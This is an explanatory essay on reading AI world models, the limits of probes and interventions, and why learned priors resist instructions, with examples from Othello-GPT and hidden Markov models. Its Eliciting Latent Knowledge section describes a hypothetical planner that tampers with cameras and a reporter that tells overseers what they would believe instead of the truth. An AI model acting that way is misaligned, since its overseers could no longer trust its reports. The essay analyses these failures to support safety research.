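# Reading an AI system's learned world model, and why learned priors resist explicit instructions

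## What a learned world model, a learned prior and an override are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the program does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. During this training, the network forms internal patterns that correspond to things outside it, such as the positions of pieces on a game board or the number of legs on an animal in a photograph. Researchers try to read these patterns. They also study why a model often keeps to an expectation from its training after a user has plainly told it not to.

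One case shows both problems. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models (systems that take pictures and text and reply in text) realistic pictures of familiar animals with one extra leg. For a five-legged dog, the reply was nearly always "four". Across their whole benchmark, which covers more than animals, they also tried starting each question with an instruction to ignore prior knowledge and go only by the image. This hardly changed the scores. In another experiment, they trained a simple classifier on the numbers computed by the image-processing part of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The classifier told four-legged from five-legged animals about 95% of the time, while the model kept answering "four". The experiments used different models, so they are not a single clean demonstration. Still, the small model seems to have contained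 the leg count, or something closely correlated with it, in a readable form that had almost no effect on its reply.

### From training to an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, each prediction is scored by a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training procedure then adjusts each of the network's numbers, called weights, in the direction that makes the loss slightly smaller. In Persuasion's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, says that training strengthens connections when the network gets an answer right and weakens them when it gets one wrong, billions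 of times over. This procedure doesn't specify what the network should represent, but text in which dogs have four legs vastly outnumbers text in which they have five, and every four-legged example pushes the weights the same way. A later stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant and produces much of its tendency to follow instructions.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process their input in a stack of layers. At every position in the text the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it:

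stream after layer n = stream after layer n−1 + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between positions, so that the word "it" can take in information from an earlier "dog". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. In the small language model inside LLaVA-OneVision, it is 896 numbers long. For a picture, an image encoder produces lists of numbers, a small adapter converts them to the length the language model uses, and the language model processes them alongside the words.

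After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to get the output probabilities. To compare two candidate answers, researchers often use the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answers' probabilities. If "four" has probability 0.90 and "five" has 0.09, the ratio is 10 and the log-odds is about 2.3.

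Much of the research on activations treats a concept as a direction among these numbers. In a stream only two numbers wide, for example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) might stand for "dog". An activation of (3, 4) would then contain "dog" with strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Adding two units of the direction gives (4.2, 5.6), with strength 7. Researchers can therefore read a concept with a weighted sum and strengthen it with an addition, which is a large part of why the idea is popular.

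*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls this the linear representation hypothesis. It distinguishes a strong version, that directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, that they describe some concepts well. The weak version has good support, because linear classifiers work on many models and concepts, and adding a direction often changes behaviour in the expected way. But researchers have found representations that curve or spread over several interacting parts of the space, which is evidence against the strong version. A model may represent far more concepts than it has numbers to hold them, so that directions overlap slightly and a single number helps represent several unrelated concepts. Even if adding a direction makes a model refuse requests, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

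### What counts as a world model

A world model, in the full sense, is a set of internal representations that track the state and rules of whatever the data describe, and that the network uses to produce its output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to define precisely what tracking the state means, because they had seen heated arguments in which the point of dispute was unclear. They leave the rules, meaning what follows from an action, for later work.

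Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. A camera, which they write as an observation function α, turns the room into input X, and the network turns X into motor commands Y. Cut the network at some layer. Its first part, f₁, carries the input to activations Z, and its second part, f₂, carries Z to the output. The activations contain a world model M if there is a function g that reads M off the activations, and a function φ₁ that gets M from the world directly, such that

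φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The small circle means "applied after". Here M is the robot's position on a floor plan. Someone standing in the room with the plan could mark that position, and φ₁ represents this step. The other route goes through the camera, the first layers and the readout g. The equation requires both routes to give approximately the same position.

As it stands, this condition is too easy to satisfy, because one could pick any g and call its output the "model". Li and colleagues therefore require g and φ₁ to come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. Usually g must be linear or pick out a single neuron, and φ₁ must be something a person can describe. The choice of classes can affect the result, since the same activations might fail with a linear g but pass with a slightly more complicated one.

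Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read M straight from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model does not by itself show that the network learned a world model. Li and colleagues give a second example from dynamical systems. If a system has n variables and an instrument records one number at a time, 2n + 1 successive readings are generally enough to reconstruct the whole state, so a network given those readings would contain a representation of the full system without having learned it. One practical check is to replace f₁ with a random function and see whether the readout still works.

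A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read M from the output. Li and colleagues do not use the word in its other sense, for abilities that appear suddenly during training. A network trained to rate the sentiment of reviews has to represent sentiment internally, so finding it there does not count as emergence. Li and colleagues' favourite example of an emergent model is a 2017 network that other researchers had trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether the reviewer was pleased.

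In a *causal* world model, some aspect of the network's output, such as its tone, must also follow from M, and that aspect must vary. LLaVA-OneVision does not meet the variation requirement in the leg-counting experiment because it said "four" to almost every picture, so there was hardly any variation in its answers for a leg count to explain. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete if M determines the whole output, which they expect only in artificial tasks such as modular addition. They also allow for *local* world models, which hold only in some situations, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will have local ones at best.

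Under this definition, good performance does not show that a system has a world model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the table models the game. A network can also have a decent world model and still produce part of its output from brittle rules of thumb.

### Three standards for a reliable reading

Someone who claims to have reliably read a representation may mean that the property is *decodable*, that the model *uses* it, or that the reading *stays correct* on new kinds of input. In the Persuasion interview, Bau reduces the study of network internals to "what does it know, and what does it use?", which covers decoding and use but not new kinds of input.

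A property is decodable if a probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train on activations, predicts it on examples it has not seen. The LLaVA-OneVision result is of this sort. Its test set held 696 pictures, and guessing would have scored 50%. The weakness of such results is that activations contain a great many numbers. As Li and colleagues point out, some linear function of them will probably pick out some simple fact about the world that the rest of the network ignores. (Not every reading method starts from a chosen property; the Jacobian lens, for one, lists the words that an activation would tend to make the model say.)

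To show that a model uses the information in an activation, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The 2017 researchers did this with their sentiment neuron. Human readers judged the network's reviews to be negative when the neuron was fixed at zero and positive when it was fixed at one. This is much better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy. But Barez and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee control, since other parts of a network can make up for the altered one, and an intervention that works on one model may do nothing useful on another.

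A reading stays correct on new kinds of input only if the probe has learned to detect the property itself, not something that merely accompanied it in the training examples. Vo and colleagues have not shown this for the leg-count probe. They made its training and test pictures the same way, using an image generator to add the fifth leg, so the probe may have learned partly to detect traces of the editing. They got even higher accuracy on plain drawings of four or five rectangles, which suggests that the image encoder does represent number. But they trained a new probe on new pictures for that test, so we still don't know how the first probe would do on rectangles or cartoon dogs. Anyone monitoring a model in use needs this third kind of reliability, because the inputs that matter most will probably be ones nobody had when they trained the probe.

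### Learned priors, parametric knowledge and overrides

A learned prior is an expectation, fixed by training, that favours some outputs before the model takes the prompt into account. Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights rather than from the prompt. The two overlap, and "dogs have four legs" is both, but some priors have no fact behind them. For example, vision-language models tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions whatever the question, so *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left such questions out of its counting test. Expectations can also come from the input, in which case they are not learned priors. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern of its neighbours, and the models often gave the count that the pattern would predict. Nobody had drawn those grids before, so that expectation came from the picture.

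A wrong answer alone doesn't show that a model has a learned prior, because the model may just be bad at counting. Vo and colleagues first checked that their models named and counted the unaltered subjects correctly, and then recorded how often the wrong answers matched the usual count. Alzahrani and colleagues sort each reply to an altered picture as correct, as matching the usual count, or as some other error. If a model couldn't count, its wrong answers would vary instead of clustering at the usual count. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) similarly compares pictures that agree with the prior answer with pictures that conflict with it.

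An override happens when an explicit instruction, or evidence in the prompt, outweighs a learned prior. Log-odds can show an instruction's effect even when it does not override the prior. Suppose the odds of a model answering "four" rather than "five" are ten to one, and an instruction to count only what is visible lowers them to three to one. The log-odds fall from 2.3 to 1.1, but "four" is still the likelier answer. "Five" becomes likelier only when the log-odds fall below zero. Recording only the answers would miss the smaller shift, while reporting only the shift may make an instruction look more effective than a user would find it.

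The phrase "conscious override" comes from human psychology. People have a similar difficulty in the Stroop test, where they name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. When the word "red" is printed in blue, they take longer to say "blue" and make more mistakes than with a neutral word, even though they know the word's meaning is irrelevant.

Visual illusions can persist even when the viewer knows they are illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads point outward on one line and inward on the other. Measuring the lines corrects the viewer's belief, but they still look unequal.

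In the white-bear experiment, published in 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to speak their thoughts aloud for five minutes without thinking of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever one came to mind. The bear kept coming to mind. When they were later free to think of it, they did so more often than people who had been thinking of it from the start.

These cases resemble the five-legged dog only loosely. People in a Stroop test mostly get the colour right in the end, and someone who has measured the two lines can report that they are equal, but the model's final answer is wrong. When Alzahrani and colleagues showed people altered pictures, nearly all the answers were right, with or without a warning. For an AI system, "conscious override" means only that somebody has put an explicit instruction against the prior into the prompt. The term does not imply that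 the model experiences a conflict, or anything else.

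## What theory says about recovering a world model and overriding a prior

Li and colleagues' definition gives researchers a way to test whether a network contains a world model, but it doesn't settle whether a capable system must contain one or whether anybody could read it. Theorists have approached both questions with proofs and thought experiments about idealised systems, so how far their conclusions apply to real models depends on whether those models meet the assumptions.

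### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at a wide range of long tasks, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment. For every state s, action a and next state s′, the reconstruction recovers the probability P that taking a in s leads to s′. Li and colleagues had left this part of a world model, what follows from an action, for later work. For such agents, the result counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without any internal representation.

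The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and probabilities that never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, sees the current state completely, and never acts at random. Somebody gives it goals made up of ordered steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal may also offer alternatives, any one of which will do. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative. The agent's failure rate δ compares it with a perfect agent: for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, and the error is limited by

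|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a sticky door opens on 20% of pushes, and a researcher wants to learn this figure from a robot. The researcher gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can first raise its left arm, and then the door must open at most k times in 100 pushes. Or it can first raise its right arm, and then the door must open more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door sticks, so its only real decision is which alternative to bet on. Its first movement reveals the bet, so the researcher doesn't need it to push the door. If k is 5, the right arm is the better choice, because the door will almost certainly open more than five times. If k is 40, the left arm is better. The researcher tries one value of k after another and notes where the robot switches arms. A perfect agent switches to the left arm at k = 20, because the chance of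 at most 19 openings is 46% and the chance of at most 20 is 56%. Dividing 20 by the 100 pushes gives 20%.

That first movement, plus two steps for each push, gives the goal a depth of 201. With a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / (200 × 0.9)), or about 0.042, so the estimate must lie between roughly 0.16 and 0.24. For this particular door, a robot with that failure rate would still have to switch at exactly 20. The bound is looser because it covers every case. Halving it takes about four times as many pushes. The bound is less informative for rare events. If the door opened on only 1% of pushes, the bound would be about 0.0105, larger than the probability itself, so the theorem would not guarantee that the agent had learned that the door can open at all.

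The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only pursues goals for its next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the desired state, but not how likely. If pushing and pulling a door work equally well, the same choices are optimal whether both succeed 1% of the time or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues used a case like this to prove that no procedure can narrow down the probabilities from the choices of a perfect short-sighted agent. Goals that take several steps require the agent to compare the chances of different combinations of outcomes, and those comparisons depend on the actual probabilities.

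They also tried a simpler version of the extraction on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, yet the extraction still worked well on average. But these agents had built an explicit model from their experience and planned with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the procedure can recover a model without looking inside the agent, but it doesn't test whether an agent without such a built-in model would form one.

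According to the theorem, the world model is contained in the agent's policy, which is the set of actions it takes for each goal and history. An enormous lookup table with the right entries would therefore contain a world model, whereas Li and colleagues deny that a lookup table models tic-tac-toe. A network computes its policy from its activations, so the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must also contain this information, though perhaps in a form that no simple probe could read. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else.

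An agent's success implies that it has a good world model, but an agent might also have a good model and plan badly with it. The procedure might then recover little, and Richens and colleagues suggest that probing could do better in that case. The five-legged dog looks like an example, since the leg count could be read from inside a model that answered wrongly. The procedure also assumes that the agent pursues the goals it is given. If it pursued some other goal, its first move would no longer reveal which outcome it considered more likely.

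Cifuentes (2026) showed in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that two of the original assumptions are unnecessary. The theorem also applies to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half, and to agents that observe their environment imperfectly. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states and the agent can achieve one without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This is a problem for anyone who judges an AI system by what cameras show.

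### Training a model to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a system in which one model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner picks actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may then "know" about the tampering, in the sense that it represents the tampering and uses that to predict the images, although a person watching the screen would see nothing wrong. Ordinary training can produce such knowledge. In a talk that Gerlach announced in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano gave the example of a video model that infers objects' positions and velocities because they help it predict the next frame.

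The obvious solution is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the prediction model's activations. In the ARC report's main example, the question is whether a diamond is still in the vault that protects it. People label the cases they are sure about, and training adjusts the reporter to match their labels. At least two kinds of reporter would match them well. A direct translator reports whether the prediction model represents the diamond as present. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer.

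| What happens | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | present | present | present |
| A thief takes it in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | gone | present | present, if anyone labels the case |

In the first two cases both reporters have the same loss, so training does not favour the translator. The essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* likens the result to a coin flip. If the photograph fools the labellers even a few times, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

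A probe trained on human labels is a small reporter and has the same weakness. High accuracy on the labelled examples can't show whether it detects a fact or people's beliefs about that fact. To tell these apart, researchers would need examples that people get wrong, but they are least likely to have correct labels for those.

Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies and found a possible failure for each. One was to favour simpler reporters, since looking up a fact ought to be simpler than simulating a person. But if the prediction model's concepts are very unlike human ones, translating them could be more complicated than the simulation. ARC describes this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. Another remedy was to penalise reporters that do a lot of computation, because a full simulation of a person would be slow, but a crude simulation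 might still be faster than translation. A third was to give the labellers AI assistance, which would reduce the number of cases they get wrong but perhaps not eliminate them.

All these failures are hypothetical. ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal if it could conceive of one failure, but a real network might learn to translate. In the same talk, Christiano argued that even a method limited to easy cases, where nobody would seriously dispute what the model knows or how to put it into words, would provide much of what safe deployment needs. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the page of a later research project, observes that the most common practical approach is still to ask the model what it thinks. That can be reasonable in some settings. But the hypothetical failures show that a good record on questions people can check is not enough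 to establish honesty on questions they can't, and experiments are needed to find out how often real reporters go wrong.

### Why the mapping has to be simple

Interventions seem to avoid some of these problems, because they check whether the model uses what researchers have read from it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a general theory of such checks, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about networks. Researchers propose an algorithm with named intermediate steps, then look for a mapping between those steps and the network's activations.

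For example, a network might have to decide whether two pairs of symbols are of the same kind, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, researchers run it on two inputs. They copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds the first pair's result from one run into the other, and see whether the final answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

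A single result may involve many neurons at once, so researchers first convert the activations into a new list of the same length in which each result has its own entries. They make the swap there and convert the list back. Usually they allow only linear conversions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without some such limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, there is always a conversion that perfectly matches a network to any algorithm that gives the same answers on ordinary inputs, however the algorithm reaches them. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations at each layer can lead to every possible output.

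A made-up example shows why this happens. Suppose a network receives two bits, and its activation is a single number: 0.1 for the input 00, 0.5 for 01, 0.7 for 10 and 0.9 for 11. An unrestricted mapping can determine whether the bits are equal by listing the answer for each number. This would work with any four different numbers, even random ones, because each number identifies the input. For an intervention, the mapping must also run backwards, and it can then choose whichever activation produces the output that the algorithm requires. A linear readout with one cut-off fails here because the two inputs with equal bits lie at opposite ends. If it had succeeded, we would have learned something about how the network arranges its information.

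Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in practice. On the task with pairs of symbols, non-linear mappings reached over 80% accuracy in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. In language models with random weights, their mappings reached 100% accuracy on a task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a bag to" with "Mary". As the models were trained, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the mapping may therefore be more informative than accuracy alone.

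Restricting the mapping makes failure possible again, so a success is informative. This is also why Li and colleagues insist on simple readouts. But a linear mapping may miss curved representations, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. Repeating the test on a network with random weights is a useful safeguard here too. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by using one fixed procedure for every agent instead of fitting a mapping to each.

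### A world model without labels

Most of these methods start from a question somebody already has, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that such questions will cover very little of what a powerful system knows. His argument comes from his view of the brain, which Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes as divided into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex and a few other structures, produces little of use at birth and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem supplies innate drives.

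If future AI systems have a similar design, Byrnes expects their world models to contain millions of unlabeled entries. Some would stand for concepts that the system had invented and that people have no word for. The system would also keep learning, so its entries would keep changing, and researchers would have to pause it repeatedly to redo their work. Byrnes compares interpreting such a model to judging how Magnus Carlsen is doing in a chess game from a list of the connections in his brain.

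Critics argue that a world model should be easier to read if designers keep it separate from the part that chooses actions. Byrnes replies that this helps only if somebody has a workable plan for reading it. A better objection is that overseers may not need to read the whole model. Carlsen's steering subsystem guides his learning even though it doesn't understand chess. Designers could similarly train a component to predict, from the system's activations, a few things that people understand.

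That is close to what a probe does, and it would make the job much smaller. But people would still have to supply the labels, which brings back the reporter problem, and the component would miss any concept that nobody had thought to look for. Byrnes is reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, so his argument is best read as an estimate of how much work a complete reading would need, and it doesn't settle how much of that work safety requires.

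### An instruction as evidence against a prior

None of these arguments predicts when a model will follow an instruction that conflicts with its training. The simplest account treats the instruction as evidence and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. Let H be the habitual answer, R the requested answer and I the instruction. According to the rule, P(H | I) = P(I | H) × P(H) / P(I), and the same holds for R. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(I), and taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

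ln[ P(H | I) / P(R | I) ] = ln[ P(H) / P(R) ] + ln[ P(I | H) / P(I | R) ]

The log-odds after the instruction equal the prior log-odds plus the instruction's contribution. This contribution is negative when this kind of instruction came before answers like R more reliably than before answers like H in the training data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior log-odds are +6 in favour of the habitual answer, or about 403 to 1. The instruction contributes −4, meaning it is about 55 times as likely to appear with the requested answer as with the habitual one. The result is +2, or about 7.4 to 1, so the model still gives the habitual answer 88% of the time. The instruction has a large effect, raising the probability of the requested answer from about 0.25% to 12%, but to a user the model would still seem to mostly ignore the request. If the system always outputs the most likely answer,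 it will give the habitual one every time, and the instruction will seem to have no effect.

The same instruction has very different results with weaker and stronger priors:

| Prior log-odds | Habitual answer before | Log-odds after −4 | Habitual answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 88% | −2 | 12% |
| +4 | 98% | 0 | 50% |
| +6 | 99.75% | +2 | 88% |
| +8 | 99.97% | +4 | 98% |

A model with a prior of +4 and one with a prior of +8 would look almost identical to a user without the instruction, but when given it, the first follows it half the time and the second hardly ever does. Researchers who record only a model's usual answers therefore have little basis for predicting which of its habits an instruction can override.

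A reasonable first guess is that a transformer adds the contributions of a prior and an instruction. The log-odds between two single-token answers equal the difference between their final scores, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream from which the model computes those scores. Small networks trained on simple random processes also seem to represent probabilities and update them in a roughly Bayesian way. But what one layer adds can depend on what earlier layers added, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that the prior and the instruction contribute separately.

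Experiments could refute this separation. An instruction might shrink the prior to, say, a third of its size instead of subtracting a fixed 4 from the log-odds. Both accounts turn a prior of +6 into +2. But subtraction turns a prior of +3 into −1, which favors the requested answer, while shrinking turns it into +1, which still favors the habitual one. Researchers can tell the two accounts apart by measuring the log-odds with and without the same instruction on questions whose priors differ in strength.

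Researchers can also test whether the effects of instructions add up. If they do, two independent instructions of −4 log-odds each would take a prior of +6 to −2, leaving the habitual answer with a probability of 12%. Repeating one sentence would probably do less, because the second copy contains no new information. An instruction such as "Do not say four" might even make "four" more likely, because it mentions the habitual answer.

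The simple account fits the five-legged dog badly in one respect. An instruction to go only by the image contains no information about the number of legs, so by itself it is not evidence for "five". It can help only by changing how much the picture counts relative to the prior. A version that allows for this is

log-odds = w₁ × prior + w₂ × evidence from the picture

where the instruction may change the weights w₁ and w₂. Take a prior of +6, evidence from the picture of −5, and both weights equal to 1. The result is +1 and the habit wins. If the instruction doubles w₂, the result is −4 and the model says "five". But if only −0.2 of evidence from the picture reaches the answer, doubling its weight moves the result from +5.8 to +5.6, and the model goes on saying "four". Experimenters can distinguish these cases by varying the picture and the instruction separately, and by measuring inside the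 model how far the evidence from the picture gets.

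## Small networks trained on worlds whose rules are known

When a small network is trained on a game, a random process or simulated planets, a short program can compute the true state at every step. Researchers can then check what they read from the network's activations against that state. They often can't do this with a language model, because nobody can write down the full state of the world behind a newspaper article.

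### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can alter many squares. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre, which start filled. The training data contained no picture of the board, no rules, and no explicit information about which squares are adjacent.

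After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with the move C5, about a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, compared with 26.7% on a network with random weights, so training seemed to have added little. A small non-linear probe reduced the error to 1.7%. Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible mappings can find structure that isn't there, but the same non-linear probe still had an error rate of about 25% on the random network, so the extra flexibility made little difference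 unless the network had been trained.

To find out whether Othello-GPT used this board, the researchers adjusted an activation in small steps until the probe's output changed to a different disc on one square. They then ran the rest of the network and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer partly restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit at each later layer. They counted both illegal moves and missing legal ones as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. The second result is especially strong evidence that the network used the board, since it can't have memorised the right moves for positions that never occur.

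Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could read the board accurately when trained to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly better than the non-linear probe. The network's representation of the board was therefore simpler than the earlier, poor linear result had suggested.

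The change matters so much because the players alternate. If a disc is +1 when it belongs to the current player and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, then a black disc is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a white disc is the reverse. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply this number by another that stands for whose turn it is, which a non-linear probe can do but a weighted sum cannot. The 75% figure also fits this account. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75%.

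Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by adding a "mine" direction to the residual stream. This left an average of 0.10 errors, as good as the more laborious method. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variable. Othello offers few sensible ways to describe a disc, and it still took a second team to find the right one. Someone looking for a concept like "the user is joking" has many more candidates to try.

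Late in the game, Othello-GPT seems to use a simpler rule alongside its internal representation of the board. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have such a rule because each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Editing the board representation still changed the late-game predictions, so the network seems to keep using it too.

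### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves in an Othello game determine the position exactly. In many other settings, the data leave the state uncertain, and a predictor can at best give each possible state a probability. A simple example is a hidden Markov model, which moves between states that an observer can't see and emits a visible symbol at every step.

Take a process with two states, A and B. In A it emits "1" with probability 0.8, and in B with probability 0.3. Otherwise it emits "0". After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a "1" applies Bayes' rule:

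P(A | 1) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.727

This is the probability that the process was in A when it emitted the symbol. It may have switched since then, so the probability that it is in A now is

0.9 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 ≈ 0.682

The "1" adds ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, to the log-odds, just as an instruction added to the prior in the simple Bayesian account. The possible switch then lowers the total to 0.76.

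If a second "1" follows, the belief in A rises to 0.781. If a "0" follows, it falls to 0.404. Seeing "0" and then "1" gives 0.505 instead, because the more recent symbol is stronger evidence of the current state.

Both steps fit into one formula. If η is the row of current beliefs and x is the new symbol, then

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x from one state and then moving to a given next state. For "1", the row for A is (0.72, 0.08) and the row for B is (0.03, 0.27). Multiplying beliefs of (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.375, 0.175), and dividing by the total of 0.55 gives the updated beliefs, (0.682, 0.318).

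Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a network trained on such symbols would represent these beliefs, although it never sees the states. If so, researchers can work out in advance what pattern the activations should contain. With two states, every belief is a point on a line from "certainly B" to "certainly A". With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For Mess3, a three-state process they used, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle.

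They trained a transformer on Mess3 and calculated the correct belief b for each input sequence. Then they fitted a linear map from the 64-number activation a to the belief:

b ≈ Wa + c

Researchers choose the weights W and constants c that minimize the average squared error. Suppose a network stored b, the belief in A from the two-state example, as the pair (3 + 2b, 5 − b). After one "1", b is 0.682, so the pair would be (4.364, 4.318). Multiplying the first number by 0.5 and subtracting 1.5 gives back 0.682. Real activations mix the belief with much other information, so researchers have to estimate the weights from many examples.

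The map recovered the fractal from the network's activations, even when Shai and colleagues fitted it on 20% of the examples and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong input, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce the fractal by itself.

Mess3's beliefs correspond exactly to its next-symbol probabilities, so a network trained on it might represent only those probabilities. Another process separates beliefs from next-symbol probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the third depends on both, so a network that kept only what it needed to predict the next symbol would lose the first bit too early. In the trained network, distances between the beliefs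 read from the activations closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). They matched distances between the next-symbol probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the activations from all layers, so someone probing one layer at a time would have missed it.

These experiments didn't test whether the network used the beliefs. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two random processes that each received the other's output as input. A transformer trained on the combined sequence represented its beliefs about the two processes in separate parts of the residual stream. The researchers replaced the belief about one process with a belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the one that Bayes'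 rule gives for the new belief. The method did not work on every process they tried. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a transformer builds up these beliefs through attention, which gathers the evidence from earlier symbols.

### When the representations form

In the Mess3 network, the fractal emerged gradually from a shapeless cloud of points during training, and the readings became more accurate as the network's predictions improved. The beliefs in Ehrlich and colleagues' network formed over the first few hundred training steps. By step 50,000, the linear map fitted them almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992.

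An early representation may be simpler than the world it describes. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined five independent processes, each with three hidden states, so that every token encoded one symbol from each process. A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination of hidden states, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to track each process separately. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, so the network had separated the processes.

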